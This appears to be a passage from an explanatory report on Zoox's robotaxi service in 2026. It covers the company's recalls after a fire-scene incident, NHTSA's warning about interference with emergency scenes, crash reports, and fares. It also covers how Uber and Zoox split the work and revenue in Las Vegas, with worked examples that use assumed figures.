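Teleguidance got the robotaxi out, as intended, but using cameras to direct a reversing vehicle near firefighters is delicate, especially in smoke. In March, Senator Edward Markey (2026) had urged NHTSA to investigate remote assistance across the industry after finding that companies' standards and qualifications for the work varied widely. Zoox did not report how long the robotaxi stood in the fire scene or how long the remote worker took to respond.

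Zoox told NHTSA about the event on June 25, as its exemption required. It reviewed its records and concluded that nothing similar had happened before. Zoox added an interim remedy only after the Safety Committee decided on a recall on July 7. The remedy strengthened Zoox's "existing operational measures" for keeping vehicles away from active fires, but Zoox did not describe those measures. They had evidently not been enough on June 20, and 17 days is a long time to wait before strengthening them.

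On July 15 Zoox released software that was better at detecting and responding to heavy smoke. It left blank the section of the recall form for the cause of the defect. Readers therefore can't tell whether the sensors failed to pick up the smoke, the software mistook it for something harmless, or the software recognized it and planned badly, each of which would need a different repair.

In July, after a robotaxi drove into smoke, Zoox recalled its 105 driverless robotaxis. The recall left out the retrofitted test cars, perhaps because their safety drivers can see smoke for themselves. The drop from 332 recalled vehicles in December to 105 in July therefore doesn't show that the fleet shrank. Barmann (2026), in *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke*, mistakenly wrote that the company had recalled all of its autonomous vehicles.

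### NHTSA's warning about emergency scenes

On July 8, the day after Zoox's committee met, NHTSA (2026) published its administrator's letter to developers about driverless cars that interfere with emergency workers. Morrison complained that some cars had driven right into places where emergency crews were working, and that some had got in the way of ambulances or firefighters. Others had missed signs of an emergency such as smoke, fire, flares, traffic cones and flashing lights. A human driver who got in the way like this could face a fine or jail.

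Morrison called the problem a "functional insufficiency", a safety engineering term for a system that hasn't broken down but can't adequately handle the situations it meets. Morrison added that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" A developer therefore can't blame failures at them on bad luck or slightly too little testing.

The letter named no companies. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* argued that the details pointed toward Waymo, which has by far the largest fleet. Waymo also recalled thousands of robotaxis after some drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. But Zoox may well have been part of the pattern. NHTSA had known about Zoox's incident at a fire scene for almost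 two weeks when it wrote the letter, and the incident fits two of Morrison's examples, driving into an emergency scene and failing to recognize smoke.

Morrison wrote that the agency would schedule meetings with developers by the end of July to hear their solutions, and that it would use its enforcement powers against any that did not deal with serious safety concerns. The July date was for meetings, though headlines made it sound like a deadline for repairs. NHTSA's accompanying press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, also listed the rules the agency was loosening for the industry. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) observed that scrutiny was accelerating along with innovation. NHTSA granted Zoox its commercial exemption exactly three weeks after the letter.

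Zoox's statement that it had had only one such event is probably true, but its fleet is small. Its robotaxis had driven about 3 million miles by August. At that rate, a fleet that drove as far as Waymo's 220 million miles would enter about 73 fire scenes. A rate based on one event is very uncertain, and the true figure could be far lower or several times higher. The calculation mainly shows why a regulator might worry about a fault that a small company has seen once.

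### Other crashes

The best-known Zoox crash of 2026 did not lead to a recall. On January 17, a street-outreach worker in San Francisco's Mission District opened the driver's door of his parked 1977 Cadillac, and a robotaxi driving along 15th Street hit the door. The man's manager told Mission Local (2026) that the impact smashed the man's hand and that he also had neck and back pain. At the scene, he declined to go to the hospital because he did not want to leave the damaged car, but he sought treatment later.

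Zoox said the man suddenly opened the door, the robotaxi detected it and tried to avoid it, and contact was "unavoidable". It also said the robotaxi did not hit the man himself, which is consistent with the door having injured his hand. San Francisco police opened an investigation, and California's DMV met with the company (O'Kane, 2026, *San Francisco Police Department investigating Zoox collision with a parked car*).

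California law requires people to check for traffic before opening a car door, so the man may bear much of the responsibility. But whether the crash was unavoidable depends on how fast the robotaxi was going and how much room it had left beside the parked cars, since a cautious driver leaves room for opening doors. Video would probably show whether the robotaxi could have avoided the crash. Zoox promised to show the video to regulators but refused to publish it.

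In July, another driver rear-ended an occupied robotaxi in Austin. The passenger felt "dazed" and "kind of woozy" and asked for emergency services, but the entry republished by Platform Aeronaut lists the crash as having no reported injuries.

Most of the other reports since the public service opened involve Highlander test cars:

- In October 2025, an SUV cut in front of a test car that was approaching the passenger pickup area at Terminal 3 in Las Vegas (Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30610-11990* (2025)).
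- In January 2026, an SUV in San Francisco pulled into the parking lane, then swerved back in front of a test car. The test car braked hard, and someone in its back seat reported soreness (Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30610-14090* (2026)).
- In February, an SUV and a test car collided in Santa Monica as the test car prepared to change lanes, causing a minor injury (Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30610-14167* (2026)).
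- In March, an oncoming garbage truck in Austin hit a test car that was slowing down for it (Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30610-14264* (2026)).
- In June, also in Austin, a safety driver took over from the software after another motorist waved the car through a left turn, and then crashed (Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30610-15465* (2026)).

A person was driving in the June crash, but the federal data lists the driving system as engaged because of the 30-second reporting rule. Zoox blames the other driver in most of the other crashes, but NHTSA warns in its guide to the data, *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, that reports may be incomplete or unverified.

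When sudden braking injures a safety driver without a crash, the injury does not appear in crash reports. Zoox safety drivers had up to eight injuries in 2024 and 2025, according to a TechCrunch count of federal workplace data summarized in *谷歌亚马逊自动驾驶翻车！安全员变身试验品* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技. Zoox finished its fix for needless hard braking in November 2024, but the combined count for the two years doesn't show how many of the injuries came later.

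Much less is known about the period since Zoox began charging fares on August 10. Platform Aeronaut's list of crash reports stops in July 2026 and includes only vehicles the site tracks. News outlets do not seem to have reported another Zoox recall since August, or a crash on a paid or Uber ride. But the Uber service opened only on November 16, and NHTSA publishes crash reports with a delay, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that there were no such incidents.

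Zoox files its recalls with NHTSA as equipment recalls because the defective product is the driving software, so a search of the agency's site should cover equipment as well as vehicles. Zoox also gives each recall its own number. The December recall was 25-04 and the July recall was 26-01, so there was apparently none in between. Another recall in 2026 would presumably be 26-02.

### The five recalls compared

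The days in the table run from the event that Zoox gives as the start of each case to the day it finished updating the vehicles in use. For the first recall, that event was the earlier of two motorcycle crashes, though NHTSA eventually linked the fault to four collisions.

| Recall | Event | Fault | Days to full fix | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25E-019 | Motorcycles hit two test cars, April 2024 | Needless hard braking | 197 | Minor injuries in three of the four collisions |
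| 25E-029 | Robotaxi hit a car leaving a driveway, April 2025 | Overconfident prediction | 9 | The other driver later claimed neck, back and wrist pain |
| 25E-037 | Scooter rider hit a robotaxi, which then moved off, May 2025 | Losing track of a person beside the vehicle | 13 | Chipped tooth and jaw pain, from the first impact |
| 25E-090 | Wide right turn, August 2025 | Needless lane crossings | 115 | None |
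| 26E-044 | Robotaxi entered a fire scene, June 2026 | Failure to detect heavy smoke | 25 | None |

Zoox acted fastest in the two cases where it had halted its driverless vehicles. Having an idle fleet gave it a reason to hurry, but those two faults may also have been simpler. The lane crossings had several causes. In the braking case, Zoox spent months arguing that there was no defect, although it updated its vehicles during that time.

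The first three recalls followed collisions, while the last two followed events without a collision. This may be progress, but NHTSA had also begun to watch more closely, through the reporting conditions of the demonstration exemption it granted three weeks before the wide turn. In 2024, Zoox was reluctant to file a recall over two crashes, so it might not have filed one over a near miss.

### A working system or weak testing?

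One can read this record as evidence that Zoox's safety process works. Zoox noticed a wide turn that hurt nobody, searched its data for similar turns, and fixed the fault before it caused a crash. After the fire, it informed NHTSA within five days and updated every robotaxi within 25 days.

Zoox deserves a little less credit for disclosing the faults quickly than for fixing them quickly. Its exemption required it to report the fire scene incident promptly, and the public learned of both faults only after the new software was in the vehicles.

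All five faults came to light on public roads. The less favorable reading is that ordinary driving keeps exposing faults that Zoox's simulations and closed-course tests should have caught. The recalls alone don't prove this, because faults caught before release don't lead to recalls. A company that found 99 faults in the laboratory and one on the road would have the same recall record as a company that found only the one on the road.

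The lane crossings were partly foreseeable. Engineers can easily miss a combination such as a late route change at a busy intersection, but double-parked cars are common in cities. Smoke is the clearest failure of foresight. NHTSA had listed it among the prohibited conditions in August 2025, ten months before the fire, so Zoox knew that its software had to recognize it. The software version that failed had been on the road for about eight weeks. On this evidence, Zoox seems better at repairing faults than at anticipating them, which is tolerable with 105 robotaxis but would be much less so with thousands.

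Zoox could settle much of the argument by publishing how many serious faults it finds before and after each release, figures it probably already has. If it finds most faults before release, and the number found on the road per million miles falls over time, the favorable reading is right. The number of recalls per year can't show this, because a growing fleet will meet more unusual situations even if its software improves. Zoox could also disclose whether its list of hazards included heavy smoke before June 20 and, if so, how often it had predicted that a robotaxi would drive into it. If smoke wasn't on the list, that would point to a gap in the analysis. If it was, the tests must have been too easy or the prediction wrong.

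Some of the repairs are easier to check than others. The vehicles were crossing lane lines about four times a week, so a few months of data after December 19 would show whether the second update stopped this. The smoke update is much harder to judge from driving alone. If robotaxis with the old software entered a fire scene once every 3 million miles, the fleet would have to drive about 9 million miles without a repeat before chance became an unlikely explanation. That is three times as far as Zoox's robotaxis had driven by August, so for now the evidence has to come from staged tests with real smoke, and Zoox has not published any.

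## Booking a ride, from Zoox's own app to Uber's

Zoox was running a taxi service while it found and fixed these faults. For the first 14 months, the public could book a robotaxi only on Zoox's own app, at first for free and later for a fare. Since November 16, 2026, Uber riders in Las Vegas who order an ordinary Uber may also get a robotaxi, but they can't choose one when they book.

### Free rides between five stops

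When the public service opened in September 2025, Zoox had about 50 robotaxis, most in Las Vegas and the rest in San Francisco (Mathews, *Amazon-owned Zoox launches free, limited public service in Las Vegas*, 2025). The five original stops were three hotels, the Topgolf driving range and Area15, an entertainment complex. Five stops make only ten pairs, so the service was closer to a shuttle than a taxi. Levinson said the goal was to keep adding destinations until Zoox worked like Uber or Lyft (Las Vegas Review-Journal, *Zoox launches its Las Vegas robotaxi service*, 2025).

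Zoox picked up riders in each destination's ride-hailing zone. According to The Robot Report, Zoox also had its own waiting areas at Resorts World and Area15, where an employee helped people use the app.

The Las Vegas Review-Journal's transport columnist took four rides that autumn and described the process in *Zoox Las Vegas robotaxi*. The app shows the robotaxi approaching and may substitute a closer one that has just become free. When it arrives, the rider checks its license plate against the one in the app and presses a button to open the doors. Passengers then fasten their seat belts and press "start ride" on a screen inside. The columnist waited about 15 minutes on average and found the rides smooth, without the jerkiness of other autonomous vehicles the columnist had tried. Levinson went along on one of the rides, so that trip was not quite an ordinary customer's.

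The robotaxi chooses the route. It drove the columnist down the Strip from Resorts World to Topgolf, but returned through the Luxor's parking lot and along roads to the west, which is less fun for a tourist who wants to see the lights.

By autumn 2026 the service had many more stops. *Zoox Robotaxis in Las Vegas*, a post on the local blog Las Vegas Then and Now, lists 16, including the Bellagio, the Wynn, the Sphere, the convention center and two airport terminals, which it counts as one stop. That makes 120 possible pairs of stops. Seven of the 16 are MGM resorts, which helps explain why Zoox and Uber wanted an agreement with MGM about pickups.

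The blog lists no stops downtown, but Kommersant included downtown in the area where Uber riders could get a Zoox in November. The list may be incomplete, or Zoox may have expanded in between. Either way, customers of Zoox's own app still had to go to a designated pickup point more than a year after Levinson described the goal.

### The fare

Since August 10, 2026, Zoox has charged a fixed starting amount plus charges for distance and time, along with any location fees and taxes that apply. At invented rates of $5 to start, $2 a mile and 50 cents a minute, a four-mile ride expected to take 16 minutes would cost $5 + $8 + $8, or $21. A $3 concert venue fee would raise the fare to $24 before tax.

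The actual rates are not public, and Zoox declined to give them, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon’s Zoox to Levy Fares, in US First for Controls-Free Taxis* (2026). A spokesperson told InsideEVs that fares would work this way "to begin", so the formula could change. It is also unclear whether Zoox raises prices at busy times, as Uber does.

The price Zoox shows before booking is based on the best available route, and it doesn't go up if the robotaxi takes a longer one, KTNV reported. This protection is useful because passengers have no driver to question about a detour. The robotaxis also can't use freeways, so the route may already be indirect.

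Zoox said it wanted its prices to be competitive with the "comfort" tier of other ride-hailing companies. That tier offers newer, roomier cars and typically costs 20% to 40% more than a standard ride, according to Reuters. If a standard ride costs $20, a Zoox ride should cost roughly $24 to $28.

The blogger at Las Vegas Then and Now paid $28 for a Zoox from the airport to the Bellagio. The blogger estimated that a standard ride-hailing trip on that route usually costs about $20 plus a tip, and that a taxi costs about the same as the Zoox. They considered the Zoox "essentially at parity" with Uber and Lyft because nobody has to tip a robotaxi, but a $20 ride with a 20% tip costs $24, and the tip would have to be 40% to match the Zoox fare. This is only one ride, and the price may have included an airport fee, so fares on the Strip could compare better.

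### Rides and riders

Zoox's usage figures are easy to misread because some reports count riders and others count rides. One ride can carry up to four riders.

| Source | Date of the figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| De Alba | March 2026 | More than 300,000 riders |
| Axios | August 2026 | Nearly 1 million riders |
| KTNV | August 2026 | Nearly one million riders |
| Insurance Journal | August 2026 | 1 million riders |
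| TNW | August 2026 | Nearly 1 million rides in the summary, but nearly one million passengers in the article |

The March figure comes from *Zoox Robotaxis to Debut on Uber App in Las Vegas* (De Alba, 2026). The August figures are evidently all the same four-city total. TNW's *Zoox will start charging for robotaxi rides in Las Vegas* gives that total as both riders and rides, but both can be right only if almost everyone rode alone. "Riders" is more likely correct, since most of the reports use it and KTNV attributes the rider count to the company.

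Zoox probably counts someone who took ten rides as ten "riders," because it can count the passengers on each trip but can't easily tell whether a customer's friends have ridden before.

Waymo counts trips rather than riders, so its totals aren't directly comparable with Zoox's. If the average Zoox trip carries two people, a million riders took about 500,000 trips, which is about how many Waymo completes in a week.

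Zoox carried roughly 300,000 riders in its first six months of public service and nearly 700,000 in the next five, so the monthly average almost tripled. But all these rides were free, so a count of rides since August 10 would measure demand better. Evans, Zoox's chief executive, said that after building the technology there was "a new hard that's coming, which is paid operations", according to TNW.

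### Ordering an Uber and getting a Zoox

Uber may assign a Zoox robotaxi to a rider in Las Vegas who requests UberX, Comfort, Electric, Comfort Electric, or Wait & Save, a cheaper option for people willing to wait longer, according to Technopolis News. A robotaxi must be available, and the trip must stay within its service area. Riders can't select a Zoox in the Uber app.

Before ordering, riders can turn on a preference for autonomous cars under Ride Preferences in the app's settings. This improves the odds of getting one but doesn't guarantee it. Uber has not published how much difference it makes. In a May 2026 notice, *Autonomous vehicles are coming to more cities*, Uber told drivers that autonomous cars were a small part of its network and that their availability varied by place and time of day.

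The preference covers any robotaxi, so a rider who hopes for a Zoox may get one of Motional's Hyundais instead. Motional's cars have been on Uber in Las Vegas since March, at first with an employee behind the wheel. They began driving without one on December 2, according to Focal News' *Motional, Uber launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (2026). Wait & Save is on the published list for Zoox but not on the one for Motional, so a robotaxi booked that way is presumably a Zoox.

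Uber (2026) describes the next steps in most detail in its announcement of the Motional service. Uber notifies riders whenever it matches them with a robotaxi, and they can accept it or switch to a car with a driver. The process is probably the same for Zoox, because Uber's May notice also describes accepting an autonomous ride as the rider's choice. Riders nervous about driverless cars therefore don't need to avoid UberX, but they should read the notification before walking to the curb.

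Motional riders use the Uber app to unlock the car and start the trip. With a Zoox, the app presumably has to open the sliding doors too, since there is no driver to do it. In Zoox's own app, customers can choose the color of the robotaxi's lights and a sound to help them find it in a crowd. Axios also described ZooxCast, which lets the vehicle recognize a customer's phone after they pair it once. It is unclear whether either feature works for people who book through Uber. Without them, an Uber rider would have to rely on the license plate, which is harder to read at night among several identical robotaxis.

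During a Motional trip, riders can reach a person for help through the Uber app or the screen in the car. Uber is also the natural place for Zoox riders to ask about booking or payment, but a problem with the vehicle is better reported on its touchscreen because Zoox runs teleguidance itself.

Uber riders pay no surcharge for a Zoox, Kommersant reported. An UberX rider therefore pays the UberX price for a vehicle that Zoox tries to price like a Comfort ride on its own app. On a trip that costs $20 by UberX, the rider would save about $4 to $8 if Zoox meets its pricing goal, and Wait & Save could be cheaper still. But riders can't count on getting a Zoox through Uber, so Zoox's app is the better choice for someone who specifically wants to try the vehicle. Other riders have little reason to use it.

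Uber plans to add an option for ordering an autonomous car. That option would presumably include Motional's cars too, so riders still won't be able to choose a Zoox unless Uber also lets them pick the company.

### How often would Uber send a Zoox?

Uber and Zoox have not published the figures needed to calculate the odds of a match, but an example shows roughly how they work. All of these inputs are assumptions:

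- Zoox has 50 robotaxis working in Las Vegas at the same time.
- Each completes two rides an hour.
- Half of those rides come from Uber and half from Zoox's own app.
- Uber receives 2,000 requests an hour for eligible types of ride that start and end in the service area.
- Riders accept every match.

The first assumption is close to Gioino's August estimate of how many robotaxis were running on the Strip. The second is roughly consistent with Zoox's ridership of nearly 700,000 between March and August, or about 4,800 riders a day. With 100 robotaxis and two people per ride, that is 24 rides per vehicle per day, or two an hour for 12 hours. The other inputs are guesses.

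Fifty robotaxis would complete 100 rides an hour, 50 of them for Uber. The chance that a given request gets a Zoox would then be 50 in 2,000, or 2.5%. A visitor who takes six such trips over a long weekend would have about a 14% chance of getting at least one Zoox.

Suppose that 200 of the 2,000 riders turn on the preference, making each of them five times as likely as the others to get a Zoox. Their chance rises to about 9% per trip, or 43% over six trips, while everyone else's falls to 1.8% per trip. Even if Uber gave every available Zoox to these 200 riders, only one in four would get one. If all 2,000 turned the preference on, each rider's chance would return to 2.5%, because the number of robotaxis would stay the same.

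The result depends heavily on the inputs. This table changes one or two at a time and leaves out the preference:

| Assumption | Zoox rides for Uber per hour | Eligible Uber requests per hour | Chance of a Zoox |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 50 | 2,000 | 2.5% |
| Uber gets only a quarter of Zoox's rides | 25 | 2,000 | 1.25% |
| Zoox has 100 robotaxis working | 100 | 2,000 | 5% |
| Uber has half as many eligible requests | 50 | 1,000 | 5% |
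| Zoox has 100 robotaxis and Uber has half as many requests | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |

The actual chance of getting a Zoox would also vary by location. A rider outside a hotel where a Zoox has just dropped someone off is much more likely to be matched with it than a rider a mile away. Some riders will decline the match, which frees the robotaxi for someone else. Motional's cars would raise the chance of getting a robotaxi, but not of getting a Zoox.

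The example also suggests why Uber hasn't yet added a button for autonomous rides. If 200 people an hour pressed it and the Zoox fleet could serve 50, the other 150 would have to wait a long time or give up, unless Motional could carry them. Now, most of them get a car with a driver and may never know the robotaxis were all busy.

### Waits, walks and missed cars

The most obvious complaint about Zoox's own app is the wait. The blogger at Las Vegas Then and Now waited 35 minutes at the airport for a first paid ride, more than twice the average for the columnist's four free rides a year earlier. Five rides are too few to show that the service has got slower, but it plausibly may have. Zoox had gone from five stops to about 16 while its fleet had grown much less, so the nearest available robotaxi could easily be farther away. The airport is also hard for a small fleet to serve, since many people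 arrive at once.

The columnist predicted in 2025 that "dozens of vehicles" would be enough to meet demand at five locations. That was reasonable then, but with each new stop, the same vehicles have to cover more places. Until Zoox has many more vehicles, it has to choose between serving more places and picking people up quickly.

Uber can hide much of this problem. If the nearest Zoox is 35 minutes away, Uber can send a human driver who is five minutes away, and a rider who doesn't want their match can probably switch. Zoox's app offers only Zoox's vehicles. Its customers can open Uber instead, but they may already have waited for a while by then.

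The blogger also tells riders to walk to a pickup point before requesting the ride, whereas a human Uber driver can often come to the customer. The walk is a small inconvenience for someone staying at the Bellagio, but it can make the service useless for someone at a restaurant between two stops or at a home away from the Strip. Drop-offs have the same limitation.

Uber riders may get a little more choice of locations, but probably not much. When Motional's cars joined the app in March, Uber limited them to designated locations on the Strip, including the ride-hailing zones at Resorts World and Encore, but allowed curbside pickups downtown and in the Town Square shopping district. If Zoox follows a similar pattern, Uber riders on the Strip will still have to find the right zone, without the employee who helped Zoox's first customers at Resorts World. Better signs at MGM's hotels should help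 riders there.

John Mehaffey, a Las Vegas casino expert quoted by the same blog, wrote "I wouldn't use Zoox" after seeing several of the robotaxis make mistakes outside Park MGM, though none crashed. He didn't describe the mistakes in that remark or say how serious they were. Mistakes are plausible at hotel entrances, where taxis, delivery vans and people with suitcases compete for the same few yards of curb and drivers often wave each other through.

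The people who did ride were much happier. The columnist enjoyed the trips even after the novelty wore off, and the blogger would do it again "in a heartbeat". The blogger had wondered whether the air conditioning could cope with a Las Vegas summer in a car with so much glass, and it did. The car also has plenty of floor space for luggage, though perhaps not enough for four people with large suitcases. Both riders chose to try a robotaxi and had time to wait for one. Uber riders who get a Zoox by chance may be harder to please, for example if they are late for a flight and have three bags.

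## How Uber and Zoox divide the work and the money

For Zoox rides booked through Uber, Uber finds the rider and takes the payment, and Zoox does nearly everything else. At the November launch, Uber said it would not handle maintenance or other services for Zoox in Las Vegas, according to Technopolis News, which added that Uber has different arrangements with other developers. Technopolis News is a small outlet and may be the only one to have reported this, but the report is consistent with Zoox's practice of running its own depots. The companies have not said how they divide the fare.

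### Who does what

Outsiders can reconstruct most of the division of work on an Uber trip:

| Task | Company | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Building the robotaxi | Zoox | Zoox manufactures every vehicle itself |
| Owning the fleet | Zoox | Zoox's 2025 recall reports to NHTSA |
| Cleaning and repairs | Zoox | Axios on Zoox's depots, Technopolis News on Uber's role |
| Charging | Probably Zoox | Inferred, because Zoox runs the depots |
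| Advising a robotaxi that is stuck | Zoox | Zoox employs the teleguidance staff |
| Finding the rider and assigning the vehicle | Uber | The companies' March announcement |
| Taking payment | Uber | Singh's account of Uber's strategy |
| Customer support | Probably both | Inferred: Uber for bookings and refunds, Zoox for the vehicle |
| Insuring the trip | Undisclosed | Nevada requires insurance from every permit holder |
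| Deciding where empty robotaxis wait | Undisclosed | None |

For passengers, the most important detail the companies have not disclosed is whose insurance would pay first if a rider were injured. Both companies need insurance to hold a Nevada permit, so an injured rider should have someone to claim from. Zoox built the vehicle and wrote the software, so it would probably bear most of the blame for a driving error. Uber might share the blame if it had sent the rider to a dangerous pickup point.

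Uber plans to spend more than $100 million on charging hubs for autonomous vehicles, according to Insurance Journal's *Uber And Motional Launch Commercial Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas* (2026). The hubs might help Zoox if its fleet outgrows its depots, but neither company has announced a plan for Zoox to use them.

How the companies divide the money is less clear, because their joint announcement does not mention a commission. They could have arranged it in several ways. If Uber takes a percentage of each fare, Zoox earns less whenever Uber offers a discount. If Uber pays Zoox a fixed amount per mile or per hour, Uber bears the cost of the discount, and if it pays by the hour, it also pays for the time a vehicle is empty.

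Uber's financial results don't show the rate either. In the third quarter of 2026, Uber had revenue of $14.8 billion on gross bookings of $59.8 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026). Revenue was therefore about 25% of gross bookings, which are roughly the total customers paid. But this figure covers the whole company, including food delivery, so it is a poor guide to what Uber keeps from a robotaxi fare.

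### Waymo in Austin and Atlanta

Uber does much more for Waymo than for Zoox. In Austin and Atlanta, it cleans and maintains the Waymo cars that people book through its app, according to TechSpot's *Robotaxi race heats up in Las Vegas as Hyundai and Uber enter* (2026). People in those cities can book a Waymo only through Uber's app, as EconoTimes' *Waymo Plans Direct App Bookings in Austin, Atlanta Starting January 2028* (2026) explains. Waymo can therefore operate there without finding customers or maintaining the cars itself, but it has less control over both tasks.

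Waymo and Uber have quarreled over this arrangement. According to IT之家's *Waymo计划独立进入两地Robotaxi市场，放弃与Uber合作* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report, Waymo objected to how Uber routed and cleaned the cars, while Uber felt limited in how it could deploy them. In May 2026 a group of Waymo cars got lost in Atlanta, reportedly because Uber had planned their routes badly. Uber wrote a letter about Waymo cars that had illegally passed school buses.

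Disputes like these are likely when one company's software drives the car and another company cleans it and decides where it goes, because each can blame the other for a bad ride. Zoox cleans its own cars, which avoids arguments about cleaning. It could still disagree with Uber about pickups, since Uber chooses which riders to send.

In July 2026, Waymo told Uber that it would offer rides in Austin and Atlanta on its own app from January 2028. *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta* (Popa, 2026) reported that Uber's exclusivity will end then, and an Uber spokesperson confirmed the notice. Technopolis News wrote that the deal will end then, but IT之家 gives May 2028 as the end of the agreement. If the May date is right, riders will be able to use either app for about four months, and the companies will then need a new agreement to continue. Uber has said it will keep offering Waymo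 rides for as long as both companies agree.

Losing exclusivity will help Uber in one way, by freeing it to offer other companies' robotaxis in the two cities. Zoox would be an obvious candidate because it already carries passengers in Austin.

Phoenix is a closer parallel to Las Vegas, because Waymo took bookings there through both its own app and Uber's. That arrangement lasted three years, until Waymo's cars disappeared from the Uber app (Popa, *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix after three years*, June 2026). A developer with enough customers of its own may see little reason to keep paying for Uber's.

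### Motional in Las Vegas

Motional depends on Uber much more than Zoox does. It has no consumer app, so people in Las Vegas can get its cars only through Uber, TechSpot reported. Motional and Uber signed a ten-year framework agreement in 2022 and began a pilot in Las Vegas that December, with people in the cars who could take control. Motional (2022) expected the agreement to lead to one of the largest deployments of autonomous vehicles on a major ride-hailing network, but four years later that has not happened.

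Uber and Motional launched the current service, with safety drivers, on March 13, 2026, two days after Uber announced its agreement with Zoox. In the launch announcement, the two companies promised driverless rides by the end of the year, and they began offering them on December 2.

The announcement also says that Motional's cars meet Uber's own Autonomous Safety Guidelines, but it does not explain what the guidelines require or how Uber checks compliance. The March announcement with Zoox has no equivalent statement, although Uber's chief executive, Khosrowshahi, praised Zoox's "commitment to safety" in it. Uber might still apply the same guidelines to Zoox.

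The three arrangements compare as follows:

| | Zoox in Las Vegas | Waymo in Austin and Atlanta | Motional in Las Vegas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can riders book on the developer's own app? | Yes | From January 2028 | No |
| Does Uber clean and maintain the cars? | No | Yes | Undisclosed |
| How long does the agreement last? | Several years, exact length undisclosed | Reportedly until May 2028 | Ten years from 2022 |
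| How much of the fare does Uber keep? | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

### What each company gains

Through Uber, Zoox reaches people who would never have downloaded its own app. In the March announcement, its chief executive, Evans, spoke of serving those who "already know and love the convenience of riding with Uber". Uber has 215 million monthly users worldwide, secwatch.observer reported, though that includes people who only order deliveries. Few of them are in Las Vegas at any one time, but the city has many short-term visitors who already have Uber and won't install another app for a weekend.

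In return, Zoox probably pays a commission, and it gives up some control over the customer relationship. Uber has the rider's account, payment details and trip history. Even if someone enjoys a Zoox they booked through Uber, Uber can send them a Motional car next time. Zoox limits this risk by keeping its own app, where it can reach its existing customers without Uber's permission.

Uber gains vehicles without buying, cleaning or repairing them. It also becomes less dependent on Waymo, which was already expanding without Uber. As of March, Uber had announced no new cities with Waymo beyond Austin, Atlanta and Phoenix, according to Bloomberg News' *Uber Partners With Zoox to Offer Robotaxi Rides* (2026). Oreskovic (2026) noted in *Uber ups robotaxi bet with steering-wheel free Zoox rides in Las Vegas* that Tesla had turned down Uber's offer of a partnership. Zoox is a useful alternative because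 Amazon can afford to support it for years before it makes a profit.

The weakness in Uber's strategy is that its partners can leave. Zoox could leave more easily than most, since it has its own vehicles, depots, Nevada permit and app. Motional would first have to create an app and attract customers to it. But Uber has apparently not paid for depots or vehicles for Zoox, so it would not lose much money if Zoox left.

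### When is an Uber trip worth taking?

An example with assumed figures shows how much Zoox might give up on an Uber trip. If the rider pays $15 and Uber takes a 20% commission, Uber keeps $3 and Zoox gets $12. If the same trip costs $18 on Zoox's own app, Zoox keeps all of it, which is $6 more. The $18 fare is 20% above Uber's price, in line with Zoox's aim of charging about as much as a "comfort" ride.

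Zoox therefore earns $6 less from the Uber trip. The commission accounts for $3 of the difference, and Uber's lower fare accounts for the other $3.

The Uber trip can still be worthwhile because the robotaxi might otherwise be empty. Suppose the trip would occupy the robotaxi for half an hour, and *p* is the chance that it would otherwise get a direct booking in that time. Zoox earns $12 if it accepts the Uber trip and an average of $18 × *p* if it declines. Accepting therefore earns more on average if *p* is below 12/18, or two thirds, while waiting for a direct booking earns more if *p* is higher.

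This calculation assumes that the half hour costs Zoox the same whether or not the robotaxi has a passenger. That is reasonable for the largest costs, such as the vehicle, the depot and the remote staff, but a parked robotaxi uses less electricity and needs less cleaning. If Zoox saves $3 by not making a trip, the Uber trip is worth $9 and a direct trip $15, and the threshold falls to 60%.

The threshold also depends on the commission. At 10%, Zoox would keep $13.50 of the Uber fare and should accept the trip unless the chance of a direct booking is above 75%. At 30%, it would keep $10.50, and the threshold would be about 58%.

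Zoox could also try to fill its empty vehicles by lowering its own prices. If it charged $15 on its app, it would keep $3 more than it gets from Uber for the same trip. But it would earn $3 less from every customer who would have paid $18, and the discount would attract only people who have the app or are willing to install it. Uber lets Zoox sell some rides at a lower price without cutting the price for customers on Zoox's own app.

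### How a bigger fleet changes the answer

When Zoox has few vehicles, its own customers may be enough to keep them busy. As it adds vehicles, each one is less likely to get a direct booking unless demand on the Zoox app grows just as fast.

Suppose Zoox's app receives 100 requests an hour in Las Vegas, as many as 50 robotaxis could serve at two rides an hour. If the requests arrive at random and are equally likely to go to any vehicle, the chance that a given robotaxi gets at least one in half an hour is 1 − e^(−50/*N*), where *N* is the number of robotaxis. The table compares the average earnings from waiting with the $12 from an Uber trip:

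| Robotaxis | Chance of a direct booking in half an hour | Average earnings from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 86% | $15.56 | Wait |
| 50 | 63% | $11.38 | Uber, narrowly |
| 100 | 39% | $7.08 | Uber |
| 200 | 22% | $3.98 | Uber |

With 50 robotaxis, Zoox's own app brings in exactly as many requests as the fleet can handle, but the Uber trip is still slightly better. Random requests come in clusters, so a robotaxi would get no direct request in 37% of half hours. The model is crude, because requests that a busy vehicle can't take would often go to an idle one nearby, which would improve the odds of a direct booking. It also keeps demand fixed, although more robotaxis would shorten waits and might let Zoox serve more places, which should bring more people to its app. If direct requests doubled whenever the fleet did, a robotaxi's chance of getting one in a given half hour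 would stay at 63%.

Demand also changes during the day. Zoox could probably fill every vehicle at its own price when a concert ends at the Sphere, but many may be empty on a Tuesday morning. Zoox would therefore do best to give Uber its robotaxis only in the quiet hours, while Uber would prefer to have them when its customers most want a ride. It is not public whether Zoox can withhold vehicles at busy times or must supply a minimum number, but this could matter as much to Zoox as the commission rate.

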